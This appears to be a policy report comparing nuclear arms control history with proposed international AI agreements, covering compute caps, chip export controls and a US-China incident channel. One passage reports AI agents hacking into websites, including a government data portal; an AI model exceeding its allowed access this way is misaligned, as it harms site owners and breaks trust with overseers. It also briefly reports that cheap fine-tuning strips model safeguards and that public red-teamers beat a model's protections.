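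The Soviet Union objected to the order of the steps in Baruch's plan. Other countries would have to accept inspections first, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and abandon its bomb programme while the Americans still had a monopoly. Baruch also wanted to stop any country from vetoing the punishment of a violator. Days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the existing bombs first and working out controls afterwards. This would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check on the Soviet Union, so each side was proposing that the other take its biggest risk first.

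The talks had failed by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the interpretation of Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. In their view, the NPT became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The timing is consistent with this, because serious negotiations on the treaty began in 1965, 16 years after the first Soviet test, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*.

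Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure to agree on international control of nuclear weapons "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world and expected very different things from an agreement, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of international control. For these reasons, a fairer plan might well have failed too.

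The NPT also locked in the lead of five states, and nearly every other country accepted it. The lesson of 1946 is therefore narrower than Boudreaux and colleagues suggest. A country that expects to catch up soon is unlikely to agree to stay behind. In 1946 the Soviet Union was three years from its first test, whereas most countries that joined the NPT were not trying to catch up.

### Is the nuclear analogy any use for AI?

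Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of the technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy argue that AI is too different because it is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, consists largely of software that is hard to detect, and changes quickly and unpredictably. They add that private companies develop it and that people disagree about its dangers.

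In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that the nuclear comparison distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. They also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude bomb changes that country's position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI rises continuously with its quality.

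Zaidi and Dafoe argue that once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little, but they see no obvious level at which better AI would stop being useful. An AI race may therefore have no natural stopping point. However, limits on AI could be easier to verify if slightly better AI brings only a slight advantage. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a small violation changes less. The same should apply to a cap on AI, unless a small step in development could produce a large jump in ability.

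Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. She says it can supply concepts such as deterrence, make bold proposals easier to discuss, and show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. In one of the works she reviews, Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated even the wartime American bomb project. He infers that a leading AI developer could not count on secrecy to give it time for last-minute safety work.

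Hatz is right about this, but her point does not answer the critics' main objection, which is to copying nuclear institutions. She largely agrees with them that direct copying would not work. Her sample also cannot be used to judge whether nuclear history is more instructive than the history of aviation or medicine. She included only works that drew on the nuclear case in some depth and made recommendations for AI, so most of the 43 were probably written by people who found the comparison worthwhile.

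### AI, condition by condition

The table compares nuclear weapons and AI on nine conditions that would make an agreement easier. Much of the evidence on AI comes from *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), which is about models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a copy of them is enough to run the model.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI in 2026 | Does AI meet it? |
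|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, mostly in a few countries | Yes for training the best models, less so for running others |
| Visibility | Satellites can see silos and large plants | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not | Partly |
| Few actors | Two countries built about 97 percent of all warheads | Few can train the best models, but many can adapt others | Partly |
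| Government ownership | Governments funded and controlled the early technology | Private companies lead | No |
| Limited civilian value | Mainly electricity | Uses throughout the economy | No |
| Slow change | Plants take years to build, and old designs still work | The price of a given level of performance falls at least ninefold a year | No |
| Hard to copy | Every bomb needs more fissile material | Anyone with the weights can copy them | No |
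| Shared view of the danger | Many leaders feared for humanity's survival after 1945 | Experts and governments disagree | No, but this could change |
| Vivid demonstration of harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing on that scale | No, but this could change |

The concentration of chips favors an agreement more than any other condition does. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 percent. A limit on training the most capable systems could therefore start with two governments. Chip controls leak, though, as nuclear export controls did. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under American export restrictions, released a model that it claimed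 could rival the leading ones.

Verification is also harder with chips than with uranium. Nuclear safeguards rely on measuring material, but counting the chips in a data centre does not show what they are computing. To find out, inspectors might need access to the software, which could expose commercial and military secrets. AI therefore belongs with cyber weapons and satellites in the hardest group. Baker, whose study of nuclear verification is among the 43 works, thinks however that the problem could become manageable if governments concentrate on chips and develop verification methods in advance.

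Of the conditions that AI fails to meet, low civilian value may matter most. Coe and Vaynman point out that governments between the wars could have adopted a ban on all motor vehicles that would have been easy to check, but nobody wanted to give up cars and lorries. Their model does not include that kind of loss. A strict limit on AI would cause a similar loss, because it would also restrict medical, scientific and business uses.

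The sharpest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI models can be copied. Once a model's weights are public, no agreement can recall them. Gomes reports that anyone who can retrain a model can cheaply remove its safeguards. In one experiment, ten training examples costing less than $0.20 were enough, and the method worked on a closed commercial model as well as an open one. An agreement would therefore have to apply mainly before developers release a model.

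Chip scarcity limits everyday use of AI less than it once did. The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. In February 2026 the Qwen3.5 developers released small versions of their models with instructions for running them on local computers. Training the most advanced models still takes a great deal of hardware, and Gomes finds that this hardware is becoming more concentrated. The AI that governments could control through chips is therefore increasingly limited to the most capable systems.

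Opinion about the danger could change faster than any of the technical conditions. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 turned international control of atomic energy from an idea among scientists into official American policy within a year. But the bombings also led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb project and Britain to restart its own. A disaster caused by AI could likewise persuade governments that they need an agreement, or that they must not fall behind.

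## What does the nuclear record suggest for agreements on AI?

So far, the United States and China are following the same order on AI as the superpowers did on nuclear weapons, with a communication channel before any limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before SALT I put any limit on missiles. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but did not agree to limit any AI system.

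### An incident channel before any limits

The September agreement also created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The first dialogue had already taken place that month as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The second was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place.

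The channel could matter most if an AI system did something that looked like an attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, which carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could assure the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not deliberate.

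A government can lie over a hotline or ignore it, and senior Chinese officers have left American calls unanswered in a crisis. But a hotline costs very little, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced dangerous encounters partly through yearly meetings of naval officers, who did not need to trust each other's leaders. Similar meetings of AI specialists could be useful even if nobody answered the hotline in an emergency.

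Neither government has published the details. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, lists what they still have to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what happens if a government fails to report. An AI incident will often begin inside a private company, which must tell its own government before that government can warn anyone else. The warning could get lost on the way, as Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did.

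Holding the dialogue within the trade talks is another weakness, because a dispute over tariffs could easily interrupt it. The US and Soviet navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because they had their own forum.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account, China said only that AI should remain under human control, without mentioning military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). The two governments could therefore disagree about whether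 a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, much as the United States and Russia counted deployed warheads differently under SORT.

### A cap on computing power

The nuclear treaties with the best verification limited objects that satellites or inspectors could count. The nearest equivalent for AI is compute, because training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty based on this parallel. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans until developers can build it safely.

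The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out two models anyone can already download, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about four and five times that much computation to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

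To enforce the cap, governments would locate existing chips and track new ones as they leave the factory. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, a type of advanced Nvidia chip, or the equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. A simple formula shows why the number matters:

**training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)**

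If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would take 12 days. The $160 million worth of chips in the American smuggling case would be roughly 5,000 H100s at the 2025 price. In one data centre, those chips could finish a banned run in less than three days. Inspectors might arrive after it was over, so they would need to know beforehand where nearly all the chips were.

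Baker thinks a good deal of preparation would be needed before inspecting data centres could be about as easy as inspecting nuclear sites. Engineers would have to develop ways to check what a chip is doing without exposing its owner's data and software. Governments would also need to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting large data centres would cost no more than nuclear safeguards.

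The methods were still not ready two years later. Scher and colleagues want chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms that show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one, but the coalition they propose would have to develop these mechanisms after signing. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, which would be much more intrusive than New START's 18 inspections a year.

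A more serious objection is that developers could improve their algorithms and train more capable models with the same number of operations, much as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile under SALT I. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after five years a training run at the limit would produce a model that would take 32 times as much compute to train today.

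Governments could compensate by lowering the cap, in this example to about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 chips could reach in about three weeks. Eventually the limit would apply to computers too small and common for anyone to track. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The research restrictions are probably the weakest part of their plan, because research can leave few physical traces. A compute cap could still slow progress for some years, but it would be hard to maintain for the decades they think might be necessary.

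### Chip controls and a seven-month lead

The delay from controls on nuclear supply was most useful in Libya, where the government changed its aims before it had a bomb. The United States is now using export controls to slow Chinese AI. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is the H200. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted their use of better chips in foreign data centres, where they had been renting computing power.

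Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The estimate does not show how much of this gap the controls caused, since China might have been behind without them. When Chinese developers publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek has done, other countries can use those models without first catching up on their own.

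Even New START took about a year to negotiate, so seven months is a short time for diplomacy. If American developers stopped alone, they could lose their lead before the two governments finished negotiating.

The controls may also encourage China to make its own chips. Trump acknowledged this on 20 November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop alternatives, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Supporters of the controls can reply that China would want its own chip industry anyway, and that a smaller supply of advanced chips limits what its developers can do now.

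But export controls on chips could make a compute treaty harder to verify. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which lets governments track each chip. If the controls lead China to build a separate industry, American officials will know less about how many chips it has. The time gained through export controls is therefore most useful if the two governments spend it agreeing on how to count chips.

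### What would an IAEA or an NPT for AI do?

People who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually mean an inspection agency, while an "NPT for AI" would be a bargain about who may develop the technology. The IAEA opened in 1957 but gained the right to inspect all nuclear material in most countries only later, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would gain most | Main objection |
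|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | Count chips, inspect declared data centres and report violations | Governments that want assurance about their rivals | Inspectors could learn commercial and military secrets |
| Treaty like the NPT | Let a few countries develop the most advanced AI while others give it up in return for access | The United States and China | Other countries would stay behind in a technology with many civilian uses |
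| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Hold every country to the same limit, under a council that initially has only American and Chinese members | Anyone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous | The United States would give up its lead, and other countries would have little say |

An AI treaty would have to offer other countries more than the NPT did, because most of them did not want the bomb but nearly all want the economic benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure. American policy is moving in the opposite direction. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

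An AI agency would have little to enforce without a bargain like the NPT, but governments need not wait for one before setting up the agency. The IAEA began with limited inspections, and that experience helped when the NPT gave it a larger job. A small technical body could test ways of checking chips in countries that volunteer, though it could not be expected to restrain a government that had made no promise.

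For now, even an agreement on AI seems remote. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Writing the ending into the agreement

Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment. None of them set criteria for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit terms mostly covered how a country could leave early. This omission matters more for AI because most proposals for a limit treat it as temporary. A government may refuse a pause if it cannot see how the pause would end.

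Good criteria for lifting limits on AI are hard to write. An obvious one would be that AI systems resist misuse, but testing may not show whether they do. In one case that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Counting harmful incidents would have a different flaw, since someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

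Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice of criteria. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax them. Its criteria would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If governments could not agree on the criteria within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

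A country could also withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to respond.

The weak point is that if talks fail, a government that wanted to resume development could apparently refuse both the conditions and the extension. Companies might spend the fifth year preparing for that. The ABM and INF treaties, which had no end date, lasted about twice as long as START I and New START, which had end dates. Four treaties are not much evidence, but it might be safer to keep the limits in place until governments agree on how to relax them. The withdrawal clause would then have to reassure governments that fear being trapped. Finke would reply that governments prefer a plausible way out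 when their view of a technology may change quickly.

### Having a draft ready

Political openings for arms control have often been short. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, and by the following August the superpowers had signed both the hotline agreement and the Partial Test Ban Treaty. They could move quickly because much of the work was already done. The United States and Britain, for example, had presented a draft partial test ban in August 1962. When the superpowers signed START I in 1991, their inspectors had already been visiting each other's missile bases for three years under the INF Treaty.

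Preparation mattered less for the cuts that Bush and Gorbachev announced later in 1991, which involved no inspections. Preparation also cannot create an opportunity for agreement, as the failure of the detailed Baruch Plan showed.

Scher and colleagues make a similar argument for writing an AI treaty now, though they admit that the political will for it does not exist. They also describe stages that could lead to the full agreement. The text is probably easier to prepare than the inspections. Governments could draft a treaty in weeks during a crisis, but inventing and testing a trustworthy way to inspect chips would take longer.

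### Who wants to slow down?

Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace of AI development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humans might not keep control of AI far more capable than themselves and urging researchers to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development.

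Some AI developers are asking for restraint, whereas nuclear weapons designers wanted to keep testing. However, a company loses nothing by favouring a slowdown it thinks will not happen, and one that is ahead could benefit from rules that hold back its competitors.

The American government has refused to slow AI development. Trump said in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Yet he also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", without saying what they would be. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two presidents had discussed AI guardrails earlier in the year and signed nothing.

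Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. That could help supporters of domestic regulation, but a treaty would still need a president willing to negotiate it and the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

### The case against an agreement

Limits may bind only the countries that were already careful. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme while a member. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably last only until the next closest developer caught up, likely within a couple of years. They expect the two governments to persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join. American and Soviet pressure helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but it did not stop Pakistan or North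 Korea.

An agreement could also entrench the current leaders. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. China is unlikely to accept that if it expects to close a seven-month gap. An equal cap on both countries would be fairer, but the United States would have to give up its lead, and Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his term for AI.

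The third objection is that a strict cap would delay medical, scientific and economic benefits. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how large the danger is. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a cap would halve the chance of it but forgo benefits worth 1 unit. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent without a cap would expect the cap to prevent a loss of 5 units, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent would expect it to prevent a loss of only 0.05 units, which is less than the benefits forgone.

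Scher and colleagues start from a risk of around 10 percent that humans go extinct, which they say many experts accept. But estimates of unprecedented disasters are unreliable, as the forecasts of nuclear war show. An incident channel avoids most of this dispute because it requires giving up almost no benefits, so even people whose estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold could support it.
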